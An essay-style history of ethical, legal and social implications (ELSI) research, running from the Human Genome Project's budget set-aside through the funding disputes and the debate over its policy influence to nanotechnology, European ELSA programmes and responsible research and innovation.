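# The ELSI and ELSA research model, from the Human Genome Project to AI governance

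## How the Human Genome Project came to fund the study of its own effects

Research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) is the study of how a science affects people, funded from that science's own budget. The US government started the first such programme in 1990, as part of the Human Genome Project, and still runs it. Lawyers, philosophers, historians, sociologists and clinicians do the work, mostly at universities and on grants. European funders adopted the idea in the 1990s, usually under the name ELSA (ethical, legal and social aspects), and researchers and governments now use or propose versions of it for artificial intelligence.

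The Human Genome Project was an international effort, running from 1990 to 2003, to map and sequence all of human DNA. Its US leaders were the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, and the Department of Energy, which had long studied how low doses of radiation affect the body. The maps would help geneticists find disease genes faster, and tests for those genes would reach clinics well before treatments did. People could then learn that they were likely to get an incurable illness, and an insurer or employer who saw the result would have a reason to turn them away. The history of eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children, was another cause for concern. American states had used eugenics to justify mass sterilisation, and it had helped to inspire the Holocaust.

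In *Self-Critical Federal Science*, Eric Juengst (1996) thought this history mattered more than anything new in genetic tests. Doctors already used HIV tests and cholesterol screening, which revealed more problems than doctors could treat, and nobody had thought those tests needed an ethics budget.

### From a press conference to a statute

In October 1988, James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the first head of the genome project at NIH, promised in answer to a reporter's question at a press conference that some of the project's money would go to studying its effects on society. Two feasibility studies had already listed the ethical problems, but neither had suggested that the project itself should pay for work on them. Juengst, who ran the ELSI branch at NIH from 1990 to 1994, writes that Watson decided this alone, and that the congressional subcommittee in charge of NIH's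 budget was as surprised as everyone else. Juengst considers it a mistake to believe that Congress imposed the money on NIH.

Watson's motive is still in dispute. *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, by two later directors of the programme, Boyer and McEwen, leaves open whether he was really concerned or was making a public relations move to protect the project's funding. Juengst allows for both. Many of the project's leaders remembered the argument over gene splicing in the 1970s, when biologists halted their own experiments for a time, as a success for self-policing. But geneticists also had an interest in laws against the misuse of people's genetic test results, because such laws would help their research go more smoothly. The decision to fund the programme is poor evidence for either motive, since both would have led to it.

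Some of Watson's colleagues thought funding this work was a waste. At a briefing for the heads of the NIH institutes in 1990, a senior official asked why anyone would subsidise the "vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson replied that the ethical concerns were already public, and the official asked why the NIH should publicise them further.

According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), a working group on ethics started in January 1989 to coordinate NIH and the Department of Energy. In March, NIH published its first call for proposals, built around five very general questions, including what could be learned from precedents. The Department of Energy had set aside no money for such research. At a subcommittee hearing that year, Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, told one of its officials that the department's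 decision on funding would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously or not", and asked for a commitment comparable to NIH's. It then set aside 3 percent of its genome budget. NIH also began at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991.

The working group held its first formal meeting in September 1989. After it NIH rewrote the call, and the 1990 version invited proposals on nine topics:

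1. fair treatment of people whose genetic risks are known, for instance in insurance, at work, in criminal justice, at school, in adoption and in the armed forces
2. how individuals and societies react to genetic information
3. privacy, including who owns and controls the information
4. genetic counselling and screening, including tests for conditions without a treatment
5. decisions about having children
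6. the arrival of genetics in ordinary medical practice
7. past misuses of genetics, above all eugenics
8. patents, commercial use and access to data
9. philosophical matters such as determinism and the meaning of "disease"

The list did not include the question of whether the genome project deserved its money, and critics said so at the time. Two early grantees, George Annas and Sherman Elias, answered that the project was the wrong body to fund an independent judgement of its own priority. That seems right, but somebody else then had to take up the question, and the set-aside made no provision for that.

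Congress made the share compulsory on June 10, 1993, in *Public Law 103-43* (1993), the NIH Revitalization Act. Under the text now in force, which appears in FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 285s*, the director "shall make available not less than 5 percent" for proposals on the ethical and legal issues of the genome project. The text omits the word "social", but it mentions patents specifically. The requirement is lifted for a year if the director certifies to two congressional committees that too few proposals on the ethical issues met the requirements of review. NIH had been at 5 percent for two years, so the law added no money, but it made one director's promise a duty for every later director. Francis Collins succeeded Watson that same year.

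### How the money becomes research

NIH's genome centre became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 1997. Each year it reserves at least 5 percent of its extramural budget, the part it awards to researchers elsewhere, for ELSI. It publishes calls that describe the areas it wants covered, and scholars apply with projects they have designed themselves. According to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*, small grants last one or two years and don't require preliminary data, while full research grants last three to five years and do. Independent reviewers score the applications.

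A good score does not guarantee funding. Carolyn Hutter (2026), NHGRI's acting director, writes in *Inside Extramural* that the institute has no fixed cut-off and weighs scores together with its own priorities, the applicant's career stage and the balance of the portfolio. So outsiders write the projects and judge their quality, but the institute chooses the research areas and decides which projects to fund. A bitter dispute in 1996 was partly about how much independence this leaves.

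The ELSI program mostly produces publications and trained people. In 2023, 60 percent of its funding went to research that investigators proposed and another 11 percent to training they proposed. Centres and other projects that NHGRI designed received 22 percent, and ELSI work within larger genomics studies received only 3 percent.

This was an unusual way for a government to get ethical advice. Before 1990, American biomedicine usually relied on an independent commission or an agency's advisory panel. Officials appointed the members, who deliberated and made recommendations. If the members needed research, they asked for particular studies, which the government funded through targeted contracts or grants. In the ELSI programme, the research came first, and no single body had the task of drawing conclusions from it.

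Juengst called this the "un-commission". It was to be "an institutionalized source of support" for a changing network of people who would work on policy wherever they had influence, whether in a legislature, a medical society or a research hospital. It would itself produce a body of knowledge and a community able to use it. In Juengst's examples, people come across policy questions by accident. The philosopher Madison Powers was working on what "genetic privacy" could mean and came across the question of whether scientists may disguise a family's pedigree when they publish it. No commission would have put that question on its agenda in 1990, and the ELSI planners had not either. A council of biology editors later condemned the practice on much the same grounds as Powers.

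Many people in Washington wanted a real commission. The House Committee on Government Operations reported in April 1992 that the ELSI programmes suited academic research but had no process for giving Congress timely, authoritative and independent recommendations. In a background paper for the Institute of Medicine, Kathi Hanna called the lack of a route to policy the programme's basic flaw. According to Dolan and colleagues, she also objected that only citizens who could answer a grant solicitation had a say in the agenda.

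Juengst replied that insurance law, clinical practice and public belief are too different for one body to handle, and that peer-reviewed grants put scholars about as far from government influence as public money allows. The second point is strong because a government can pick the members of a commission but has much less control over what several dozen grantees will write. The defence on access is weaker because it rests on only about twenty local public forums. Juengst was also an advocate who had built the programme and was arguing against plans to make its working group more like a commission.

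Dolan and colleagues call the reasoning behind this arrangement the "ELSI hypothesis", which holds that the best way to get informed science policy for the genome project was a formal set-aside within the project's own budget. The hypothesis combines several claims. One is that scholarship improves policy. Another is that too little of this scholarship would exist without reserved money. There is decent evidence for that claim, because Dolan and colleagues write that before 1990 there was almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology apart from narrow technology assessments and some sociology. The claim that the money belongs inside the project is much harder to test, because there was no second genome project with its ethics budget elsewhere. Dolan and colleagues conclude that the research programme should continue and should be clearer about who carries its findings to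 policymakers, but that agencies outside NIH should make the policy.

### What five percent comes to

The figures below for 2018 to 2021 come from Dolan and colleagues, and those for 1990 and 2023 come from NHGRI. The two budgets marked "about" and "at most" are calculated from the ELSI sum and its share of the budget.

| Fiscal year | Extramural budget | ELSI money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about $52 million | $1.57 million | 3% (planned) |
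| 2018 | $391 million | $21 million | 5.37% |
| 2019 | $405 million | $21 million | 5.19% |
| 2020 | $430 million | $22 million | 5.12% |
| 2021 | $437 million | $23 million | 5.26% |
| 2023 | at most $471 million | $23.53 million | at least 5% |

In 2021 the legal minimum would have been $21.85 million. NHGRI exceeded it by a little more than $1 million, and has treated the minimum almost as a target.

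Between 1990 and 2023, ELSI funding grew fifteenfold, not adjusted for inflation. The increase in ELSI's share of the genome budget from 3 to 5 percent accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and growth in the budget itself accounts for the remaining factor of nine.

The formula sets funding as a percentage of the science budget, regardless of how much trouble genetics is causing. Under this rule, a cheap science would get little money for studying its effects even if they were grave. In 2008 Congress passed a law against genetic discrimination in health insurance and employment, which dealt with part of the first topic on the 1990 list, but the percentage did not change. The programme received extra money in 2010 because of the federal stimulus package after the financial crisis. The sums are also small compared with spending on the science itself. By 1993 the NIH programme had paid out just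 over $10 million in total, which, Juengst notes, is what a single genome researcher, Eric Lander, received in that year alone.

The required minimum also depends on which budget the 5 percent is taken from. The statute applies it to the money Congress appropriates for the institute's general purpose, but NHGRI applies it only to the extramural budget. Congress gave NHGRI a total of $663.2 million for fiscal year 2026 (Hutter, 2026, *Director's Update*). Five percent of that total would be $33.2 million. NHGRI's method gives a minimum of about $22 million if the extramural budget is still near its 2021 level.

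The president's request for 2027 is $620 million, a cut of 6.5 percent. If the cut were spread evenly, the ELSI floor would fall by roughly $1.4 million, even without a decision to reduce research on the ethics of genomics.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The funding has so far held up better than the organisation around it. Disruption across NIH has been severe. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* counts 1,392 terminated grants as of April 10, 2026, with $539 million unspent, although NIH later reinstated many grants that it had ended or paused. The count covers every field, and ELSI's share is unclear.

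NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), from the ELSI programme's outside advisers, reports that the institute has lost its communications staff, cannot update its website and does not know whether it will keep one. The programme relies on researchers seeing its announced topics and applying, so the advisers discussed other ways to reach them, such as professional societies' mailing lists, "office hours" and journal articles that set out the research priorities. They also thought it imperative that NHGRI tell researchers that it values ELSI work and still has money for it. They evidently believed that applicants were no longer sure of this, even after 35 years and more than 600 projects.

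Other changes affect who gets a grant. NHGRI has cut back on calls for specific topics and steers applicants towards general NIH announcements. It also now often commits a grant's whole budget at the start, partly because it has fewer staff to manage yearly payments. A four-year project at $500,000 a year then takes $2 million from the first year's budget instead of $500,000. The same set-aside therefore starts fewer projects, at least during the changeover, even if NHGRI meets the 5 percent in full. NIH peer review panels have also been discussing only about the top third of applications. The middle third can still win funding without discussion, which leaves more of the choice to staff.

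NHGRI's main ELSI calls expire on November 19, 2026, according to its *Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*. In May, *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) proposed a renewal with only minor changes to NHGRI's advisory council. In June, NHGRI (2026) posted a forecast of the new call, listed under fiscal year 2028. The renewal keeps four broad areas: the conduct of genomic research, its use in health care, people's values and beliefs about genomics, and the role of institutions. But the emphasis has shifted. In March 2025, NHGRI had singled out studies with communities that medicine had underserved or mistreated. In the renewal text, it does not single out such studies, and it asks for "rigorous and replicable approaches that yield objective findings". Surveys fit that description more easily than historical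 research on subjects such as eugenics.

The 1993 escape clause matters more now that applicants can't easily find the programme, because the 5 percent is binding only while enough good proposals arrive. If scholars stop applying because they cannot find the calls or doubt that the money is there, a director could lawfully certify a shortage of good proposals and spend less. Neither of Hutter's reports mentions any plan to do so.

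## Who controlled the research, and what it changed

The institute that controls ELSI's funding works mainly on genomics. Critics have argued since the early 1990s that this leads to co-optation, in which a project absorbs its critics and their work ends up helping the project.

### The charge of co-optation

In 2008, Michael Yesley argued that the scientists who managed the genome project also decided what ELSI research would cover, and that they chose topics that would help genetic technology advance. He had coordinated the Department of Energy's ELSI programme at its outset, and before that he was staff director of the first national bioethics commission, which Congress created in 1974. The main topics were the treatment of people who take part in genetic studies, the use of genetic services in health care, and the protection of genetic information. Among roughly 800 grants, Yesley found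 none on embryonic stem cells, a worldwide controversy at the time. He also found no analysis of whether genetics deserved its priority in the health budget.

On this view, the literature as a whole would lean towards genetics even if every grantee reported their findings honestly, because nobody had funded research on the awkward questions.

Some of Yesley's examples are weak. Stem cell research was not part of the genome project, so the lack of grants for it may only mean that the programme kept to its subject. People who defended the programme provide better support for Yesley's argument. Juengst complained that by the mid-1990s staff had to argue longer and longer for historical and philosophical studies that had already passed peer review. In 2000 the programme's own advisers found very few legal, philosophical, theological, sociological or economic analyses among its grants. They thought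 the standard NIH research grant might be the cause, in which case the gap would be unintended, but the literature would still be lopsided.

Critics also worried that scholars who needed genome money for their next project might be less critical of genomics without realizing it. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, decided not to apply for ELSI funds to keep its views independent. Juengst answered that scholars NIH turned down could be as biased by disappointment as funded scholars were by gratitude. He suggested watching for systematic differences of opinion between the two groups. That seems the right test, but he reports no such comparison.

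He offers examples instead. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner first studied whether the genome project would harm small laboratories, and later wrote about how the project set its priorities, including those of ELSI. Dorothy Nelkin critically analysed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work. After one review meeting, a geneticist remarked that no other federal science programme "feeds the dogs that bite it". So NIH did fund critics, at least in the early years, though we can't tell from these examples how many critics never applied.

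Bioethics Today's *Nanoethics* describes a subtler effect. Nobody got rich from ELSI grants, but people whose interests already suited the programme could now do the work they wanted, and university bioethics centres grew more attractive to funders. A field could shift this way without anyone changing their mind. When asked whether the genome project would distort molecular biology, the geneticist Eric Lander predicted that it was "much more likely to distort research in bioethics".

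The co-optation may have been deliberate, judging by a remark reported by Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the programme's working group in the mid-1990s. As Dolan and colleagues relate it, Watson told a meeting on genetics policy that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". He said that if the group did do something, he wanted it to be wrong, and that he wanted Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star, to head it.

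The remark may have been a joke, and Andrews had fallen out with the genome centre by the time she published it. Watson's conduct also doesn't fit the remark well. *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* (Hanna, 1995) reports that he insisted on a seat for Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist who was sceptical of the genome project. Watson also pushed the group to go beyond surveying the issues and seek money for trials of genetic screening, and he suggested that ELSI's share of the budget could reach 10 percent by 1996.

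ELSI work constrained the Human Genome Project in at least one case, so its co-optation was not complete. Boyer and McEwen describe the case in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*. In 1995, it emerged that most of the DNA for the first human reference sequence would come from one person. The project's scientists saw no great problem because they had removed the donor's name. ELSI scholars objected that if the name ever came out, the donor and the donor's relatives could face discrimination. Staff then wrote rules for recruiting more donors and getting their proper consent, which arguably slowed the work.

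The same year, a group that included ELSI researchers recommended that scientists go back to donors for consent, or obtain a waiver, before reusing stored tissue. Many researchers objected to the cost and delay, but the recommendations became the basis for many of today's consent procedures.

These changes affected how genome research was done but didn't address whether to do it. ELSI came closest to a veto with the Human Genome Diversity Project, a plan to collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous populations. A historian with ELSI funding correctly predicted a hostile political reaction in the Third World, and both NIH and the Department of Energy held back from supporting the plan. Juengst counts this as federal science agencies restraining themselves. But the plan was a proposed sequel to the genome project, so caution about it hindered the genome project itself very little.

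### The dispute of 1996

The worst fight over control was about the two agencies' working group, whose outside experts also ran their own policy projects. NIH's genome director could dismiss most of its members at will, and part of its money came from his administrative budget.

Francis Collins strengthened the group at first. In December 1993 he argued that it should work more like a policymaking body, and he paid for two staff positions out of the budget for his own new laboratories. Andrews became chair in 1995. Early in 1996 Collins vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, the study of how genes influence behaviour. Andrews resigned in February, accusing the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and position statements. She also said that Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without a nomination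 or a vote. Collins denied stopping anyone from expressing an opinion, but he accepted that the group had "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission".

The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be independent of the genome centre. He also thought it absurd to spend 95 percent of the money on mapping and sequencing and 5 percent on the social consequences when tests were so far ahead of treatments. "What about 50:50?" he asked. An even split of the 2021 extramural budget would have given ELSI nearly $220 million instead of $23 million. More money alone would not have settled the quarrel with Collins, because the director would still have had a veto over the budget. Duster's demand for independence addressed that veto.

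On April 30 Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed an outside committee to evaluate the working group. Its eleven members included Hilgartner and the genome scientist Maynard Olson. Boyer and McEwen describe the evaluation as part of routine five-year planning and do not mention that Andrews had resigned two months earlier. Andrews thought the committee might have been set up to investigate her departure.

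The findings in NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* partly supported each side. The evaluators recorded serious concerns that the group lacked resources and independence and that NHGRI staff had not shared essential information with it, but they declined to decide whether staff had withheld anything. They also thought the group's task was too broad for any single body and that the group ranked too low in the government to make policy. Its task force on genetic testing was technically a subcommittee of a subcommittee of an advisory council within one NIH centre.

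The evaluators proposed to split the work. A small committee would advise on the ELSI grants, the NIH institutes would coordinate their rules for genetic research, and a new committee under the health secretary would handle public policy. The evaluators conceded that a fully independent critique of federal research might be impossible inside the government, but they considered the secretary's office the most independent place available. They wanted the research grants to stay within the genome project so that scholars would keep in touch with the science.

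The remaining members of the working group resigned in expectation of the new structure, and the group was gone by 1997. Dolan and colleagues offer two interpretations. One is that Collins may have used the evaluation to end a group that could set its own agenda, since the advisory groups that followed at NHGRI have mostly reviewed the grants and suggested priorities. The other is that policy work may have moved elsewhere. The health secretary chartered a committee on genetic testing in 1998. Its successor, the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society, had a wider remit and lasted until 2011.

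Both accounts are partly right. The government created the higher committee the evaluators had asked for, so policy work continued. But the genome project lost an internal body that was willing to quarrel with its director in public, and a committee in another office could not fill that role. Dolan and colleagues also doubt that many of the new bodies were truly independent of NIH's priorities.

The dispute is weaker evidence about who controlled the grants, because Collins vetoed a working group project, and peer-reviewed research had more protection. In the early 1990s, NIH cancelled an ELSI grant for a conference on crime, but reinstated it after the decision caused a national controversy.

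### From grant to law

Congress had doubted for years that ELSI research would reach anyone who could act on it. At a hearing in 1991, Representative Bob Wise asked NIH director Bernadine Healy what would happen if an ELSI group had a good idea for a law. Healy said that the reports were independent and open to everyone, including Congress. But a formal recommendation would go through the health department, then the White House budget office, and then to the president's staff. An administration that disliked the idea could stop it at any of these stages.

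The House Committee on Government Operations published its report the following April. The committee found that the programmes could not make policy, complained that they had no clear timetable or priorities, and proposed an advisory commission funded partly from ELSI grant money. It accepted that scholars could set a research agenda by themselves, but argued that setting a policy agenda also required people with a stake in the outcome, such as insurers, employers and disabled people.

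Yesley later contrasted ELSI research with the commission he had worked for in the 1970s. The law that created the commission required the health secretary to carry out its recommendations or explain why not, while nobody has to respond to an ELSI grantee's journal article.

Defenders of the programme point to three legal results. One is a clause in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), under which a genetic risk does not count as a pre-existing condition in someone who isn't ill. The working group had set up a task force on insurance in 1991, with members from the industry and consumer groups. The task force recommended that insurers not use any information about a person's past, present or future health to deny coverage. The working group's chair, Nancy Wexler, briefed Hillary Clinton on the recommendations at an awards dinner, and the Clinton administration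 put them into its health reform bill of 1993.

That bill failed. Juengst, who was there, traces the task force's influence as far as the bill, but the link from the bill to HIPAA rests mainly on their similarity. Insurers' trade associations and Congress's own research office were studying the same problem, so the clause might well have appeared without ELSI. The journalist Hoke, in *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates*, described the programme's overlap with health reform as "serendipitous".

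A less famous case is better documented. In 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to protect people with genetic risks under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Hanna reported that the commission's final rules included none of the group's recommendations. But ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department kept negotiating with the commission, and by April 1995 it agreed that the act covered genetic tests of job applicants. It isn't clear whose argument persuaded the commission.

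Defenders of ELSI cite the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 more than any other achievement. Dolan and colleagues list it among ELSI's concrete results, and Boyer and McEwen write that early legal and ethical studies laid a foundation for it. Benowitz (2014), in *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The ELSI Experiment*, credits ELSI research on discrimination with helping to bring it about. Benowitz worked for NHGRI, Boyer and McEwen ran the ELSI programme, and Dolan and her colleagues receive salary support from it. None of them identifies a study that changed the bill or won votes for it.

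Yesley, writing shortly before the act passed, thought the research had almost nothing to do with it. Nearly every state already had a similar law, with little or no input from ELSI. Supporters in Congress, urged on by Collins, argued that fear of discrimination kept people away from genetic tests and studies, but Yesley found that they could cite virtually no ELSI research to support this. He may have been too strict, because scholars can make legislators familiar with a problem without being cited. Still, the available evidence links the act more clearly to Collins's lobbying than to any grant. The act is also weak evidence against the charge of co-optation, since geneticists had their own reasons for wanting it.

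The third result is the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling against Myriad Genetics, a company with patents on two genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer. The Court held that nobody can patent a natural stretch of DNA just by isolating it. According to Dolan and colleagues, ELSI research informed a report by the health secretary's committee on genetics, which became part of the evidence in the case. ELSI's influence is better documented here than for HIPAA or the 2008 act. This doesn't establish that the report decided the case, because the Court based its ruling on the legal doctrine that products of nature can't be patented. But gene patents were generally accepted practice, so the research is evidence against Yesley's claim that ELSI never challenged genetics. The research also reached the Court through the kind of committee that the 1996 evaluators had recommended.

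The programme listed patents among its topics in 1990, but Hanna reports that the working group neglected them, partly because it believed other staff were dealing with them. Boyer and McEwen admit that the programme could not have a major influence on patent policy until after 2004, when it began to fund large research centres, including one at Duke University that took up the subject.

ELSI research more clearly changed professional rules. ELSI meetings in 1991 and 1992 showed that geneticists who studied whole families disagreed about basic matters, such as whether to recruit people through their relatives. NIH's office for protecting research subjects then worked with ELSI grantees and others on new guidance, which went to every research ethics board in the country.

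In another example, the programme called in 1991 for studies of how to offer tests to people who might carry the cystic fibrosis gene. Hanna expected the results to arrive too late to matter much for policy, but in 1997 they were the basis for an NIH consensus conference, and two medical societies used the conference's recommendations in their practice guidelines. McEwen told Benowitz that ELSI had most influenced how researchers do genomics, which fits these cases better than the claims about Congress do.

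Wylie Burke and other ELSI scholars, drawing on their experience at the ELSI research centres, argued in 2015 that requiring such programmes to show a direct effect on policy would be a mistake. Dolan and colleagues agree. This is reasonable for a single grant, since a historian of eugenics can do valuable work that no legislator reads. It is less convincing for the programme as a whole, which promised policy options in its first five-year plan and whose defenders still cite the 2008 act as a success. Dolan and colleagues suggest that NHGRI should either ask people with policy expertise, instead of academics, for policy products, or train and pay a group of grantees to produce them.

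## From studying consequences to shaping research: nanotechnology, ELSA and responsible innovation

The second main criticism of ELSI is that it comes too late. A programme that studies the "implications" of a science takes the science as given, so ethicists consider how people should use a technology after scientists and funders have decided what to build. Most of the nine topics in NIH's 1990 call fit this description, since they concerned what insurers, employers, doctors and parents would do with genetic information.

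Juengst recorded an early version of the complaint in 1996. He wrote, in a passage that Dolan and colleagues quote, that some bioethicists feared ELSI money would weaken their scrutiny of the genome project by "redirecting their attention 'downstream' from the Project to its applications". The anthropologist Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett later made the stronger claim that the project's funders had agreed to support ELSI only on condition that it stayed downstream.

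In *We have never been ELSI researchers*, Myskja, Nydal and Myhr (2014) looked for evidence of such a condition. Robert Cook-Deegan's history of the project offers some support, because it links political backing for ELSI to worries about particular consequences, such as more prenatal testing and abortion. But the public statements of the programme's first leaders don't suggest a plan to keep ethicists away from the science. A deliberate bargain is much harder to show than the downstream focus, which is fairly clear from the topics studied.

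### The trouble with starting early

Beginning sooner is the obvious remedy, but it leaves ethicists with less evidence. Dolan and colleagues report the objection that ethical work on new technologies relies on "speculative ethics", which recommends policies based on possible harms instead of evidence. Scholars may exaggerate those harms without meaning to. The resulting "ethics hype" can misinform the public, lead to bad policy and turn people against promising research.

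David Collingridge described the underlying problem in 1980. Early in a technology's development, changing course is easy but the effects are hard to predict. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is widely used and difficult to change. The downstream critique and the complaint about speculation each correspond to half of this dilemma, so a programme that avoids one will tend to face the other.

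### Two witnesses on nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, gave the US government a chance to try again. On April 9, 2003, the House Science Committee held a hearing on a bill to fund nanotechnology. The hearing record, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, contains two very different opinions of ELSI as a model.

Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, wanted her field to copy the Human Genome Project's ELSI model. She believed the genome project had met little public opposition because it paid for open debate from the start, whereas the makers of genetically modified crops had shared too little information and suffered a backlash. She asked Congress to put 5 percent of nanotechnology research money into studies of its social, ethical and environmental effects, which would have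 been close to $50 million of the nearly $1 billion planned for that year. Colvin guessed the actual share was below 1 percent.

Scientists showed little interest in the subject either. When the Environmental Protection Agency invited proposals on uses of nanotechnology, it received more than a hundred. Its call for research on environmental harm, which offered much smaller awards, drew only a handful.

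Colvin also gave a good example of speculation crowding out a question that scientists could answer. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had made people afraid of swarms of tiny robots, while nobody knew whether the nanoscale particles already in some sunscreens were safe. Early work on a technology's effects can therefore rest on evidence, at least where part of the technology already exists and someone funds the toxicology. But Colvin argued for this funding largely by saying it would protect the industry, the motive that critics of ELSI suspected in the genome project.

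The political scientist Langdon Winner doubted that more ethicists would help, and he advised Congress against a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". He said that scholars who study the ethics of new technologies drift towards comfortable and even trivial questions, and that people in bioethics "rarely say 'no'". He still wanted rigorous studies, done by people with no financial or institutional stake in the answers.

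Winner raised questions that arise before there is any particular product, such as whether research should try to dominate nature or work with it, and whether it was wise to experiment with technologies whose effects nobody could reverse. He also thought it was common sense to start with what society needs and then look for the means. He objected that nanotechnologists instead developed a technique first and then searched for uses that might attract funding, such as drug delivery or weapons. If he was right, ethicists who study those uses begin work after the most important choice has been made.

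Winner proposed involving the public through small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much as courts choose juries. The panels would read documents, hear from researchers and people with other views, and write policy advice before products reached the market. A month later, he reported in the newsletter NetFuture (2003) that, to his surprise, the House had just passed a bill that included the panels and authorised $2.36 billion over three years.

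Myskja and colleagues object that Winner gave no evidence about ELSI research. Some scholars in any large programme probably choose easy questions, which matters little, but if Winner meant that the whole field did so, he needed to document it. They complain that others have repeated the charge, also without evidence. This is a fair criticism of his testimony, but it doesn't affect his argument for citizens' panels, which rests on the public's right to a say in what it pays for.

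President George W. Bush signed the final act in December 2003. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years and named citizens' panels as one way to gather public views, but it contained no fixed share like the one Colvin had asked for. It differed from the genome project mainly in its demand for "integrating research on societal, ethical, and environmental concerns" with nanotechnology research (quoted in Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024, *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of ‘embedded ELSI’*).

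In 2005 the National Science Foundation awarded $6.2 million to Arizona State University and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for centres on nanotechnology and society. Each grant ran for five years, so together they provided a little over $2 million a year. The Arizona centre used real-time technology assessment, in which social scientists work with researchers, companies and officials while the research is under way. Other federal money also supported work on the subject, but the law required more than ELSI had attempted without guaranteeing funding for it.

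### ELSA and the European set-asides

The European Union introduced the ELSA label in 1994, in its fourth research framework programme. Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014), in *Adapt or perish?*, explain why "implications" became "aspects". "Implications" suggests that a technology comes first and then affects society, while "aspects" allows for influence in both directions. The new name also helped researchers shed ELSI's reputation for being too supportive of genomics. Funding agencies coined the term, and researchers later worked out what it should mean.

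Several countries backed the change from ELSI to ELSA with funding. In 2001 the Dutch government gave €189 million to genomics and earmarked 4 percent, about €7.6 million, for ethical, social, economic, psychological and legal research. The national genomics organisation that it set up later raised the share to 5 percent. Part of this money went to projects that scholars designed alone, and part went to a Centre for Society and Genomics, which opened in 2004, had a budget of €25 million and ran about 50 projects with the country's 15 other genomics centres. Norway's biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes have set aside between 2 and 5 percent for such research. Britain funded a network of centres from 2002 to 2012 without tying the amount to a percentage.

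So the Europeans borrowed the American formula and changed how the researchers worked. Zwart and his colleague Nelis named four features of ELSA research in 2009, as Ryan and Blok (2023), in *Stop re-inventing the wheel*, summarise them:

- Proximity: the researchers work within or close to the scientific programmes they study.
- Anticipation: they look for problems early, and for the people who should deal with them.
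- Interactivity: companies, public bodies and citizens help to design the research agenda.
- Interdisciplinarity: philosophers, lawyers and social scientists work together and with natural scientists.

Proximity caused the most argument because it revived the fear that ELSA researchers would be co-opted. Scientists had a say in which problems these researchers took up. The work also tended to favour medicine and its familiar questions about privacy, risk and patients' autonomy, and to neglect global justice, farming and industry. Zwart and colleagues answer that closeness makes criticism more precise and up to date. They recommend letting scientists comment on drafts so that errors are caught before publication. That would probably improve accuracy, but scientists could also use their comments to press for milder criticism.

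### Responsible research and innovation

From about 2011 the European Commission promoted a new label, responsible research and innovation (RRI). The most widely used account comes from Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, who gave it four dimensions in 2013:

- Anticipation: researchers think through the possible effects of their work, including uncertain ones.
- Inclusion: people whom the work may affect take part in the discussion.
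- Reflexivity: researchers examine their own purposes and assumptions.
- Responsiveness: researchers and funders change direction if the first three give them reason to.

Responsiveness, which means changing the direction of research, is the largest addition to the ELSI model because only the people who control the research can do it. A scholar on a grant can anticipate, consult and reflect without anyone's permission.

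René von Schomberg, a Commission official and the leading advocate of RRI, said that ELSA had treated ethics as a constraint, while RRI was concerned with what good a technology should do. Zwart and colleagues call this a caricature. They argue that ELSA researchers had already worked on the design stage and with outside groups, and that official descriptions of RRI repeat much of ELSA's original aims. They think RRI's real novelty is its economic aim of helping Europe compete and create jobs. They wrote as members of the ELSA field when its Dutch funding was running out, so they had something to lose from the change of label.

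The Dutch national RRI programme asked for partnerships with industry. Its latest call listed the eligible topics and the issues that applicants had to address for each one. Researchers could now enter a project earlier, but they had less freedom to choose their questions.

The EU made RRI a theme across the whole of Horizon 2020, its research programme up to 2020, and assigned it to a section called Science with and for Society. In practice, officials worked with six "keys": ethics, science education, gender equality, open access, governance and public engagement. A funder can check several of these without asking whether a project should change course. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy, wrote that the keys "were not clearly related to RRI". According to Ryan and Blok, the ethics key covered only the proper conduct of research, and scientists and engineers participated in RRI much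 less than its literature recommended.

Horizon Europe, the next programme, has no dedicated section for this work. Calls for technical projects now often include calls for RRI research. In 2013 an expert group had proposed a similar approach, applying RRI criteria to all EU funding without new money. Including RRI in technical calls could in principle spread it more widely. But a project team can satisfy a criterion with a few paragraphs in an application, and researchers who specialised in RRI lost a major source of funds. The American set-aside is narrower and has lasted far longer, partly because Congress wrote it into law.

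Ryan and Blok argue that funders should stop replacing one label with another. They think ELSA and RRI complement each other. ELSA has more experience of placing scholars in scientific teams, and it gives ethics a central place, whereas the RRI literature often leaves "ethics" undefined. RRI has better methods for working with companies and for handling conflicts between groups with different values. Ryan and Blok wrote the paper because they were concerned that new Dutch ELSA Labs for AI did not refer to the RRI literature and might spend public money rediscovering its findings.

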